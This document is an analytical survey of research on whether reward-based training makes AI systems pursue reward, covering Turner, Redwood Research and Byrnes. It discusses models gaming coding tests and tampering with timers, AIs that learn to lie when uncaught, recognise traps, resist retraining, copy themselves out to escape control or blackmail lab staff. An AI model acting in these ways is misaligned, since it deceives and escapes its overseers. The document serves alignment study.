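Critics object that the restriction to model-free methods leaves out humans and language models, the learners that people most want to understand. In *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), an online discussion of Turner's claim, a neuroscientist who has worked on dopamine argues that the claim doesn't apply to people because they use models of the world for their important decisions. People do sacrifice themselves for others, and many say they would refuse a machine that gave them perfect experiences, but the neuroscientist thinks this is because they pursue reward badly. On this account, the distress people feel when they imagine leaving their families for the machine is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasure they would get. If so, more capable systems should pursue reward more strictly, the reverse of what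 Turner expects.

This explanation is hard to test, as the neuroscientist admits. Almost any sacrifice could be a miscalculated attempt to get reward, but it could equally show that the person cares about something else.

Turner replies to the critics that the essay analysed only the model-free case but its lesson applies more widely. The important question is how much of a system's decision comes from an explicit search for reward. A program that looks ahead and scores every plan by its reward does pursue reward. Turner says that AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines search with learned value estimates, does not. One participant in the discussion disagrees, because AlphaZero's search favours the moves with the best estimated chance of winning, and it is rewarded for winning.

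The same discussion contains an objection that applies even to model-free training. In a hypothetical game with two levers, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. An engineer uses REINFORCE to train a simple network, which takes no input and outputs a choice of lever, until it always chooses left. The engineer then stops training and swaps the rewards. The network keeps choosing left indefinitely. The engineer then trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, in the same way, but swaps the rewards from time to time during training and gives the network a record of its past rewards as input. After a swap, this network picks the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no further training. Model-free training has therefore produced a system that adjusts its behaviour to get reward.

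Unlike the networks that Williams analysed, the second network receives reward as an input. A coding model that runs its own tests and reads the results is in a similar position. So training with a policy gradient does not guarantee that reward plays no part in the system's decisions.

But the example does not show that the network wants reward in Turner's sense. Its whole task is to get reward, so it never has to choose between reward and the task. Another part of the objection is that a one-line program could do the same job by repeating its last choice while recent rewards are high and switching otherwise. The recurrent network may therefore have learned a simple response that uses reward as a cue. Turner accepts that reward can become a system's goal, and the two-lever example does not show how often it will.

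### The 2025 revision

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this meant that reward was their goal after all. Turner replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" had come to mean two things. One is reward optimization, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. The other is specification gaming, such as writing a program that only returns the answers the tests check for. Turner considers almost all the reward hacking observed in language models to be specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about.

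Turner, posting as TurnTrout, had already made this point about an OpenAI study of reward hacking. The researchers compared reward hacking to what happened in Hanoi in 1902, when the government paid a bounty for rat tails and people began farming rats. Turner objects that the rat farmers already wanted money, whereas a model does not start out wanting reward. OpenAI's model aimed to pass its tests, but it did not write that it wanted to pass them in order to get a high reward signal.

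Reward tampering and specification gaming can be hard to tell apart. One model was supposed to make a function run faster, but it overwrote the timer to return zeros. This was reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer is more like a camera that feeds information to the reward function.

A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it seeks reward either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner thinks it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about how AIs think, wanting reward as a means to something else, or wanting reward for its own sake. Turner wrote that nobody knew how to test reliably why a model acts as it does. Seven months later, Højmark and colleagues tried to do this by changing what models believe about their graders. The absence of statements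 about wanting reward is also weak evidence that a model doesn't seek it, since a model can pursue something without writing it down.

Turner stands by all three claims and cites as support an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never altered its own reward function. But Turner withdrew one of the arguments for the prediction. The argument was that reward-seeking would have to start early in training to become a system's main goal, and that a system does not know about reward at that stage. In 2022 Turner had considered why a young trash robot would not think "if putting trash away leads to reward, grab it". Turner answered that if the room happened to be blue, one might as well ask why the robot would not think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, grab it".

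That answer doesn't work for language models. Before any reinforcement, they are pretrained to predict text, some of which is about reward and AIs that seek it. They can therefore have thoughts about reward when reinforcement begins, and reward can strengthen those thoughts. Turner himself says that the 2022 essay described a robot that learned everything from its button, and that it did not analyse a system that already had knowledge before reinforcement.

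The withdrawn argument is not obviously right for animals either. Turner notes that people value friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system, but an animal can expect a reward without knowing about dopamine. Animals' brains learn to predict reward, sometimes within a few trials, and if those predictions influence which actions they choose, the learning rule can strengthen that influence. Whether they do depends on how brains are wired, which can't be inferred from the learning rule.

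How early and how often a system thinks about reward is therefore an empirical question. *Physics of RL* models the consequences of different answers, assuming that each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and that both approaches improve with practice. On a single task, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if it starts out more successful and the other approach does not catch up in time, or if it improves much faster. Varied training tasks make this more likely, provided that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become dominant. Turner raised a similar possibility in 2022. If a system learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only the maze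 task could strengthen its knowledge of mazes.

The model shows how a rare habit of thinking about reward could become dominant, but not that this happens in real training. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve the approach of reasoning about reward, an assumption its author calls probably quite unrealistic. Nobody has yet checked the model's predictions against the training of a language model.

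### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner now thinks that a reward optimizer is more likely than it seemed in 2022, for three reasons. Language models already know the concept of reward. They have also read that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may act out the stereotype once they think of themselves as clever AIs. And models have turned out to be easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably get one by asking for it or training for it. Turner still predicts that reinforcement will not produce one spontaneously, and has published the conditions under which this prediction would fail. A paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication would have to describe a system trained by reinforcement that meets all of them:

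1. When it has a clear choice, the system prefers a higher reward signal without the finished task to the finished task without a higher reward signal. It does so more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
2. This preference came from standard reinforcement training. Nobody told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding unintended solutions to tasks is not enough.

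The third condition makes the test stricter than the 2022 definition, which concerned only what a system chooses. A model might pick every action because it expects its grader to approve, but never tamper with the grader or deceive it. Turner elsewhere counts this as reward optimization, but it would not meet the third condition. The prediction could therefore hold for years even if such models became common, so its success would be weak evidence about whether trained systems are reward seekers in the broad sense.

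A second prediction is that the motive comes from stories about misbehaving AIs rather than from reinforcement. To refute it, a result would have to meet the conditions above and also tie the behaviour to reinforcement. Researchers could do this by repeating the result in a model trained on no text about AI, showing that it persists when the stereotype is removed, or tracing it convincingly to reinforcement alone. This prediction is more relevant to brains, because rats learn from reward without exposure to text about it.

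## The view that training by reward produces reward seekers

Turner was arguing against the common view in AI safety that a sufficiently capable system trained with reward would end up pursuing reward. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter gave an early statement of this worry in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), warning that a highly intelligent reinforcement learner has an incentive to short-circuit its reward sensor, since that can bring more reward than doing the task.

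The prediction that a trained system will wirehead assumes that the system is trying to maximise reward. Turner agrees that such a system would wirehead, and gives the example of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximises reward by definition. But Turner doubts that training produces anything like AIXI. People who think it does, or that it produces something close enough to matter, argue from convergence proofs, selection and the variety of training tasks.

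### The argument from convergence

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually produce the policy that earns the most reward. If those proofs applied to real systems, a system trained for long enough would behave as if reward were its goal, whatever it did at first.

Value iteration is a simple algorithm with such a proof. It keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly updates each entry:

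V(s) ← the largest, over all available actions, of r + γ · V(s′)

Here r is the reward that an action brings in situation s, s′ is the situation it leads to, and γ is the discount for waiting one step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a rat can have either a pellet worth 1 within reach or a prize worth 1,000 fifty steps down a corridor, but not both. Every value in the table starts at zero. Each round of updates carries the value of the distant prize one step closer to the rat and shrinks it by a tenth. After about fifty rounds it reaches the rat's position, where it is 1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 5.2. That is more than the value of the pellet, so the optimal policy is to walk down the corridor to the prize.

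*Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of cocaine on the other side of the world. A person who followed value iteration would go and get it, but most people never do. Turner explains that the proofs need conditions that no real learner meets. Value iteration works from a complete map of situations and rewards. An algorithm that learns from experience has to build that knowledge by trying every action in every situation many times, and a real agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself. Nothing forces it to try wireheading either, so the proofs don't show that it will become a wireheader. An agent that can plan might also deliberately avoid trying some actions.

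This defeats the guarantee, but a learner can still find one high-reward shortcut without trying everything. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model with three strategies. Cheating always earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, and failing earns 0. Each strategy has a score that determines the probability that the model uses it. Training changes the score by that probability times the difference between the strategy's reward and the average reward.

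Suppose the model starts by failing on 90% of its attempts, working honestly on 9% and cheating on 1%. The average reward is 0.082, which is 0.718 below the reward for honest work and 0.918 below the reward for cheating. The score for honest work rises by 0.09 × 0.718, or 0.065, and the score for cheating by 0.01 × 0.918, or 0.009. The score for honest work therefore rises about seven times as fast at first, even though cheating gets more reward. Once almost every attempt is honest, the average reward is about 0.8. Cheating still gets 0.2 more than that, so it gradually replaces honest work. In the smooth version of this model, training always reaches the strategy with the highest reward eventually, but a real training run may stop long before then.

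According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current language models probably finish training without learning various kinds of cheating that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried them during training.

Even full convergence would not settle whether the system seeks reward. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme case of a model that memorises the best action for every training situation. Such a model would get the maximum reward without any concept of reward.

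### The argument from selection

Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, two researchers on AI risk, have each developed a version of another argument, which does not depend on a proof of convergence. They argue that training keeps whatever scores well, and that a system that cares about reward has a reason to score well at everything.

In Mallen and Shlegeris's general version of the argument, any computation that influences a system's actions will gain influence to the extent that those actions lead training to strengthen it. They consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. If 3 of 100 tests are wrong, a model trying to write correct code passes 97, while a model seeking reward tries to pass all 100. So if the reward is flawed, training favours the reward seeker over the model the developers wanted.

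Turner's best-known reply is that the same reasoning fails for evolution. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. But it produced people who want food, sex and friends, and often use contraception. So selecting for something is not enough to produce a creature that pursues it.

The comparison with evolution shows that the selection argument is incomplete, but it is weaker as a prediction about language models. Language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement begins, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to favour.

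Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the maze. Training then equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists both possibilities for a future AI system. The system's goal might become a high score, or something that accompanied high scores in training but no longer does in new settings.

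Proponents usually answer that these correlates change from task to task, while reward does not. Seeking red objects helps in that maze but not in writing a sonnet, where the reward may depend on rhyme and metre. Wanting reward helps in both. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a system with only task-specific motives does worse on new tasks. If a system can already work out which actions would score well on a new task, training will strengthen whatever general motive leads it to take them. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns of text as well as memorising particular passages, because a general pattern is useful in far more places.

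This answer is weaker for a rat. Food tastes much the same in any maze or at any lever, so wanting food would serve a hungry rat about as well as wanting reward in general. The rat would need a broader motive only if training also rewarded it with water, warmth or company, and even then a few separate desires might be enough.

The same could be true of language models. Mallen and Shlegeris think it is quite plausible that developers use only a handful of reward functions, such as tests for code and a scoring model for everything else. A model with a separate motive for each function could then earn the maximum reward. They call such a mixture of motives a kludge, and cite a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cared about cheating in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. A model can also apply task-specific habits more quickly than it can reason about reward.

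Another difficulty is that reward is not the only goal that stays constant across tasks. A model can also try to do what its instructions ask on every task. If the reward is accurate, this model and a reward seeker earn the same, so selection favours neither. In Geodesic's analysis, whichever motive is more common at the start then comes to dominate. Suppose a model acts from the wish to help on 6% of its attempts and from the wish for reward on 3%, and all of these attempts succeed. Both motives earn equally more than the average, but the wish to help gets twice the update because it is twice as common, so the ratio between them keeps growing. In Geodesic's simulations, models that started with different mixtures of motives behaved identically on the training task and differed only in new situations.

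When each training step uses only a small batch of attempts, chance can also give one motive an early lead that it never loses. But if some of the tests are wrong, the two motives no longer get the same reward, and reward seeking can slowly become the more common motive even if it starts out rare, as cheating does in the earlier example. How well the selection argument holds therefore depends on how flawed the reward is, how common each motive is at the start and how long training lasts.

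### The argument from varied training

Geodesic's model has only one task. In *Physics of RL*, varied training can make even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward dominant, and the equations show how. Each task, or environment, has its own scoring. On any attempt, the model either reasons about reward, with probability p, or relies on skill specific to that environment. Let u be its average reward in the first case and v its average reward in the second. Its expected reward is then

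R = p · u + (1 − p) · v

Training can raise all three quantities. Each lies between 0 and 1, and depends on an underlying number through the same S-shaped curve that gave the firing probability of Williams's neuron. If training follows the slope of R, those underlying numbers change at the following rates:

- for the habit of reasoning about reward: a · p(1 − p)(u − v)
- for skill at earning reward by reasoning about it: b · p · u(1 − u)
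- for task-specific skill: c · (1 − p) · v(1 − v)

The first expression is the one given earlier for a written thought about reward, with u − v as the thought's advantage. The constants a, b and c, which *Physics of RL* calls learnabilities, set how fast each quantity can improve. The factors p and 1 − p in the other two lines mean that each skill improves only when the model uses it. When the habit is rare, the model therefore gets almost all its practice in task-specific skill.

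When there are several environments with some transfer between them, a model that comes to reason about reward more often in one also does so somewhat more often in the others. With N identical environments and a transfer of k between each pair, the first rate is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)k. Transfer of the two skills multiplies the other rates in the same way.

An example with illustrative numbers, which do not come from *Physics of RL*, shows how this can be decisive. Suppose the model reasons about reward on one attempt in a thousand, and earns 0.5 on those attempts and 0.1 on the others. Set a, b and c to 1, and assume that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully while neither skill transfers.

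While p is small, the model gets almost no practice at earning reward by reasoning about reward, so u stays near 0.5. The equations then imply that 1/p falls at the rate N(u − v). Meanwhile v climbs, reaching 0.5 after about 13 units of training time. Over that period the gap u − v adds up to about 3.6, so 1/p falls from 1,000 by about 3.6 for each environment before task-specific skill catches up.

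| Environments | What happens to reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | Peaks at 0.1004% of attempts |
| 100 | Peaks at about 0.16% |
| 200 | Peaks at about 0.35% |
| 300 | Takes over before task-specific skill catches up |

The boundary is at roughly 280 environments, which is 1,000 divided by 3.6. With fewer environments, task-specific skill overtakes reasoning about reward, which becomes less and less useful. With more, reasoning about reward becomes common enough to take practice away from task-specific skill, which then stops improving. If reasoning about reward started out ten times rarer, the boundary would be ten times higher, at about 2,800. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight line from its own simulations, including some in which the environments differ from one another.

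The boundary also depends on how fast skills are learned and how well they transfer between tasks. If task-specific skill were learned twice as fast, it would take about 560 environments for reward-seeking to prevail. If both skills transferred as fully as the habit of thinking about reward, adding environments would raise all three learning rates equally and would not change the outcome. In this symmetric version, variety helps reward-seeking only if that habit transfers between tasks better than skill at the tasks does.

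Training by reward may not produce reward seekers. One commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also carries over well to new tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same may be true of most abstract reasoning skills that developers want. Another commenter suggests that reasoning about reward might reveal good strategies in unfamiliar tasks, but that task-specific motives might make the best strategies even easier to think of.

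*Physics of RL* makes several other simplifying assumptions. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and assumes that both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, that the effects of transfer from different environments simply add together, and that the model can work out what its reward function rewards. Training runs on all environments at once, though a sequence of increasingly hard ones gave much the same pattern. The model isn't penalized for long reasoning, which would count against reward-seeking because thinking about the grader takes extra words. The paper also assumes that ordinary skill doesn't help the reward-seeking approach. But a model that can program better can also write better programs for the sake of reward, and the paper notes that including this effect would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

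The author proposes testing the theory on small language models, where researchers could control the important quantities. They would first train a model to reason about reward fairly often, and choose tasks on which this helps. They would then train it by reinforcement on single tasks and on increasingly large groups of tasks. If the theory is right, the model should need less initial reasoning about reward to become a reward seeker when the group is larger. Højmark and colleagues, who found that reward-seeking rose over a training run of OpenAI's o3, also argue that a model can score well in many environments by tracking the grader. But a rise over a single run does not show whether the variety of environments caused it.

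### The wider family of fitness-seekers

In *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Redwood Research argues that anyone persuaded by the case for reward seekers should expect other motives too. Selection depends on whether a motive gains influence over the trained system's behaviour, and reward is only one step towards that influence. An action earns reward, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the action, and reinforcement affects how the deployed system behaves. A system could want the reward, the reinforcement or the influence over deployed behaviour. Each would be a single, simple goal that applies in every task, so the arguments for reward-seeking support all three. Redwood Research calls systems with such goals fitness-seekers.

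Even within one episode, a system that wants the most total reward can act differently from one that cares only about the return on its present action. Suppose a system can earn 1 now or 1.05 one step later, and training discounts later reward by 10% per step. Waiting earns more reward over the episode, but its discounted return is about 0.95, compared with 1 for acting now, so basic reinforcement learning favours acting now. The second system would therefore do better in training. Developers may create such differences by accident, because many training methods cap the size of the update for each action, which can give two actions in the same episode slightly different incentives.

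Redwood Research also describes a test that would distinguish ordinary reward-seeking from seeking influence over the deployed AI. Developers would give a model real control over its own training inside a sealed environment and tell it so. A model that wants reward for the current episode should set its reward to the maximum if it believes them. A model that wants to influence deployment should leave the reward alone, because taking it might lead the developers to retrain the model or not deploy it.

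If developers retrain every model that takes the reward in this test until one does not, they may end up with a model that wants influence, or with a reward seeker that has learned to distrust such offers. Selection by developers weakens the claim that reward-seeking is the fittest motive, because they can discard a model that earned the maximum reward in training if they choose on other grounds.

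Redwood Research distinguishes fitness-seekers from schemers, which want influence over the deployed system as a means to something else, such as a long-term goal. A schemer has to take an extra reasoning step, concluding that it should seek reward only as long as this serves its goal. If that condition never makes a difference during training, the schemer might lose the extra step through disuse and become a plain reward seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention that there are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favors schemers. Neither point shows which motive would be more common in practice, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

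It is also unclear what a reward seeker would do after training, since there may be no reward left to earn. It might act as though training were continuing, because it cannot rule that out, or developers might keep training it while it is in use. Its motives might also change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the selection model leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation. A system that thinks about what it wants could arrive at goals that selection on its behaviour would not predict.

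## The view that it depends on how the system plans

Turner's argument concerns systems that adjust a policy directly, and the selection arguments provide little information about how a trained system makes its choices. Steven Byrnes instead considers a learner with built-in planning and asks what its plans would aim at. He thinks the human brain is such a learner, so the answer should also help explain why people want the things they do.

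Byrnes's *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* summarises the theory of the brain behind this view. On this theory, the brain learns over a lifetime by a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet reproduced in a machine. Its reward function is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. All human desires, including the desire for justice, come from it directly or indirectly. The cortex starts out knowing nothing and learns a model of the world. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject this claim about the cortex, because they think evolution built specialised modules into it. Even if they are right, the argument about planning could hold, as long as people's values still change with reward.

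### A planner and a process that edits its values

The learner in Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* predicts a plan's outcome with its world model, scores the plan with its value function, and carries out the plans that score well. It cannot run the reward function on an imagined plan to find out what reward the plan would bring. Similarly, someone who expects to be bored by a film the second time can only find out that it is even better by watching it again.

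A separate process edits the value function to match the reward received. Byrnes pictures it as a little demon inside the agent's head that doesn't understand the world or what the agent's thoughts mean. If the agent gave an event a score of 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the error is −15, and the process lowers the value of whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment.

This is much like a three-factor rule that works on concepts. The error corresponds to M, and recently active concepts have the eligibility traces. The resemblance is quite literal in one of Byrnes's examples. An animal that feels sick comes to dislike what it tasted a few hours earlier, not a few seconds or a few days earlier. Neurons in the taste area of the cortex apparently stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, which lets the brain link the sickness to the earlier taste.

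In Byrnes's view, the planner and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, but the planner on its own generally doesn't try to. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral, despite knowing that it would produce very intense feelings. Suppose the value function scores an evening with friends at 6 and an evening with cocaine at 0, while the world model correctly predicts that cocaine would bring a reward of 50. The planner chooses the friends, because the predicted reward is only a fact about the world and doesn't enter the score. This is why people don't get addicted to drugs by reading about them. Addiction comes from taking the drug, which changes the score. If the person did try cocaine, the error would be 50, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of cocaine would jump to 25, so the planner would choose it the next evening.

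The example also shows that the broad definition of a reward seeker is ambiguous. This person expects far more reward from cocaine but still chooses the friends, because the choice follows a score that past rewards have shaped. That score can contradict the person's beliefs about future reward. Any planner that follows a value function might therefore seem to choose actions because it expects them to be rewarded, even when it believes other actions would bring more reward.

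### When reward itself becomes desirable

A planner can still come to want reward if it has a concept of reward, or of feeling good, and the learning rule raises the value of that concept. Byrnes thinks that a weak wireheading drive is hard to avoid, because the learner will sometimes be thinking about reward when a reward arrives. He thinks a strong drive is easy to avoid, because food, friends and many other things will also get some of the credit.

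Timing generally makes the feeling of pleasure less likely to get credit than the food that caused it. The feeling follows the reward signal, so it gets little credit if credit goes mainly to whatever came just before the signal. But the brain may not follow this order strictly. Byrnes imagines you walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches you in the back. Your attention turns to the pain and its cause. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly assigns credit after this shift, since otherwise you would come to dread the programme. A delay that long may also give you time to notice how a reward feels, so the feeling could get credit too.

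On this view, whether the system becomes a reward seeker also depends on which concept predicted the reward first. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" and relates it to blocking, as when a rat's first food cue keeps it from learning about a second. A simple rule produces this effect by adding up the values of all the cues present, subtracting the total from the reward, and changing each cue's value by a fraction of this shared error.

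With a reward of 1 and a fraction of 0.2, the value of cue A presented alone goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and approaches 1. If cue B is then added, the combined prediction is 1 + 0, so the error is 0 and B gains no value, however often it appears. If A and B appear together from the start, each gains 0.2 on the first trial. The error is then 0.6, so each gains another 0.12, and both end up at 0.5. If B is twice as salient and gains value twice as fast, it ends up with two thirds of the value and A with one third. If the cues are equally salient but B is added when A has only reached 0.8, they split the remaining 0.2 equally, and B ends up at 0.1.

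Byrnes applies this to sweets. A child learns that eating candy predicts reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict it just as well. By then candy already accounts for the reward, so no prediction error is left to make the brain signals desirable. By the same logic, this protection can fail if the brain signals also predict some rewards that candy and the person's other concepts do not. The error then returns, and the idea of the signals can gain value.

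Some kinds of concept may also get credit more easily than others. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but not the other way round. Byrnes suspects a similar bias towards simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas, which would favour the taste of candy over a theory about neurons, but admits to being confused about how it works.

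Finally, the outcome depends on how visible the reward process is. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers an AI whose reward comes from a physical button on a wall. If the AI can see a person press the button just before each reward, it will readily credit the press and come to want it. The AI has to experience a few presses, not just hear about them, and any competing drives have to be weaker. It doesn't need millions of repetitions. People can plan a return to a restaurant after one delicious meal there, including booking a table and working out which bus to take during road works.

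A commenter on the post doubts that a smarter version of this AI would still want the button pressed, since drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replies that addicts want this because they have many other drives, and that the plan involves turning off the AI's other drives first. So even in the clearest case of an AI that wants its reward button pressed, that desire depends on the AI's other drives.

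Two stories in Byrnes's writing seem to support opposite conclusions until one applies these conditions. In the first, a machine gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You don't come to care about clouds, and if you could break into the machine and take the cookies without any other consequences, you would. This looks like evidence that an AI would grab its reward. In the second, someone has secretly put a remote-controlled device in your brain's reward system. They watch you from hiding and press a button whenever you look at a wispy cloud, and you come to like looking at wispy clouds. If they then come out and tell you about the device, you don't immediately stop liking it, and you may feel no urge to grab the remote control.

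The cookie is visible, comes after the cloud and reliably comes just before the reward, so it gets most of the credit. In the second story, nothing noticeable comes between the cloud and the reward, so looking at the cloud gets most of the credit. The cookie story therefore shows which object a learner will want, not that it will want the reward signal. The thief wants cookies, and presumably a wire alone wouldn't satisfy him.

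### What full exploration would do

These protections would eventually fail if the learner tried everything, including tampering with its own reward signal. Each experience moves the value function's prediction closer to the reward that followed. With unlimited experience of every option, the value function would predict reward perfectly, and the planner would choose wireheading because it brings the most reward. This is the guarantee from the convergence proofs applied to a planner, and it too requires more exploration than any real learner can do.

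A planner can also refuse to explore. Byrnes has never smoked a cigarette because he doesn't want to get addicted, and he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. As with Turner's trash robot and its button, smoking scores low on his present values, so he doesn't do it, no reward arrives, and the learning rule has no error to correct. People sometimes go further and change what their own brains will reward, as when someone with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. An AI might be able to intervene more directly, by lowering its own learning rate.

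In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes treats this kind of self-protection as a strong tendency with exceptions. A man in the middle of a years-long campaign to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he wants the campaign to succeed. But people often accept that their tastes will change, and some look forward to it. The tendency can also preserve bad desires, since an AI with bad goals would have the same reason to avoid experiences that might correct them.

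Besides the foresight that Turner's robot needed, avoidance works best when there is a clear first step to refuse, such as a first cigarette.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes used to think it was an open question whether a planner would try to take control of its reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* says that a robot with a reward button "might or might not" want to grab the remote control, and Byrnes hoped there that other desires would balance a weak wireheading drive. In early 2025 Byrnes wrote out both sides of the argument and favored the pessimistic one. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) gives the short version of that argument, and *The technical alignment problem*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, says that such reward functions "universally lead to egregiously misaligned AGIs".

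Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in machine learning are of this type, including points in a video game and a human reviewer's rating of an answer. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. An AI cannot learn the rule without sometimes breaking it, and nobody will catch every breach. Training therefore rewards the AI fairly consistently for following the rules, and even more consistently for following them except when it can get away with breaking them.

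The shared-error rule shows why a better desire learned earlier would not block this. Suppose an AI has learned to value honesty at 1 and seeming honest to its reviewer at 0. It keeps learning at a rate of 0.1, with a reward of 1 if the reviewer is satisfied and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, and the reviewer believes it | 1 | 1 | None |
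| Honest, but the reviewer wrongly marks it down | 1 | 0 | Honesty falls to 0.9 |
| A lie that the reviewer believes | 0 | 1 | Seeming honest rises to 0.1 |

The next honest answer that the reviewer believes has a predicted reward of 0.9 + 0.1, which is still exactly right, so it does not restore the value of honesty. After seven such pairs of mistakes, the value of honesty is 0.48 and the value of seeming honest is 0.52. The number of ordinary answers between the mistakes makes no difference. Good reviewing slows the shift, but in this simple model only perfect reviewing, or an end to the editing, would stop it. The model assumes that the AI occasionally tells a lie that works, and that it has separate concepts of honesty and seeming honest.

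Byrnes doubts that the rule "don't mislead people" is simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and therefore easier to learn, because both require a model of what the other person believes. The AI might even learn the second rule first, because it is more directly connected to something the AI can observe, namely the other person's annoyance.

Developers could also set traps, tempting the AI to escape and punishing it when it tries. Byrnes thinks this would teach the AI to recognise traps rather than remove its desire to escape. He compares it to a prisoner who has been caught a few times but would still leave during a riot if the guards were dead and the front door was open. This comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show. A prisoner wants freedom for reasons unrelated to the punishments, but it is uncertain whether the AI would want to escape in the first place.

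Byrnes expects one because a secret copy of the AI at large on the internet would help with almost any goal. The copy could run experiments for an AI that wants to write a great scientific paper, or blackmail the laboratory's staff for an AI that wants to wirehead. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the AI wanting reward. Byrnes expects that the AI would want to impress the people grading its paper rather than to write a good one, but leaves the question open.

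Byrnes concedes that the case is "not airtight", because training often fails to find an effective strategy even when one exists. After a reader's criticism, Byrnes put less weight on the claim that small deceptions lead smoothly to large ones, and granted that capable AI monitors might stop an AI from progressing too far towards large ones. The argument is mainly about future AI that learns as brains do. Byrnes extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement rather than pretraining.

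### Too much editing and too little

If continued editing pulls an AI's desires towards the flaws in its reward function, developers might stop editing at some point. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains why this replaces one problem with another.

An AI whose value function matches the reward function too closely is over-sculpted, and exploits every error in the reward function. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI may kidnap people's families to get good feedback. An AI whose value function stopped being edited too soon is under-sculpted. Its desires depend on which ones it acquired first, which might depend on the order of its training tasks or even on a random number. Its desires also rest on concepts that may not fit new situations. For example, an AI that values human flourishing might have to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist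 out of their faith. Doing so would fit some parts of the concept of flourishing and conflict with others. A person would think it over and consult their feelings, but the AI's response would depend on the details of its code.

Stopping all the editing at a set time wouldn't help if the bad desire came first, as it might with getting caught. It would be better to stop some changes and allow others, and Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way. If an all-powerful being offered to get your spouse a small bubble tea in exchange for destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens you could never meet, you would refuse, even if nobody would ever know. A reward function that depended only on behaviour would give you no reason to refuse, since you would never see the harm or be caught. But your brain also produces reward in response to thoughts, and the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant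 in itself.

It is less obvious why this unpleasantness doesn't fade, since we lose nothing by ignoring distant suffering. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a learned detector for the presence of other people, which updates only when the senses pick up an actual person, such as through a face or a voice. The rest of the time its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts about people. So ignoring absent people doesn't make us unlearn the compassion we learned from people who were present.

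One commenter points out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer and felt little compassion. The commenter thinks people learn much of their morality from culture, by reasoning about what they have been taught until they feel it. If so, a circuit that pauses its own learning would explain less of human kindness than Byrnes thinks. Rewards for thoughts are also not always safe. Byrnes thinks one of them, curiosity, makes an AI more dangerous.

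### From tracking reward to controlling it

In Byrnes's model, training pushes the value function towards reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner will try to control whatever provides the reward.

Many value functions fit the same history of rewards, and *The technical alignment problem* observes that one of them is always "I like it when there's a ground-truth reward signal". Suppose an AI has explored every option in a small world where its reward signal is out of reach, and ends up recharging its batteries in exactly the way that brings the most reward. Byrnes at first took complete exploration to imply an explicit desire for reward, but later accepted that this AI might simply want to recharge its batteries. The two desires would lead to different behavior only if someone moved the AI to a place where it could reach the signal.

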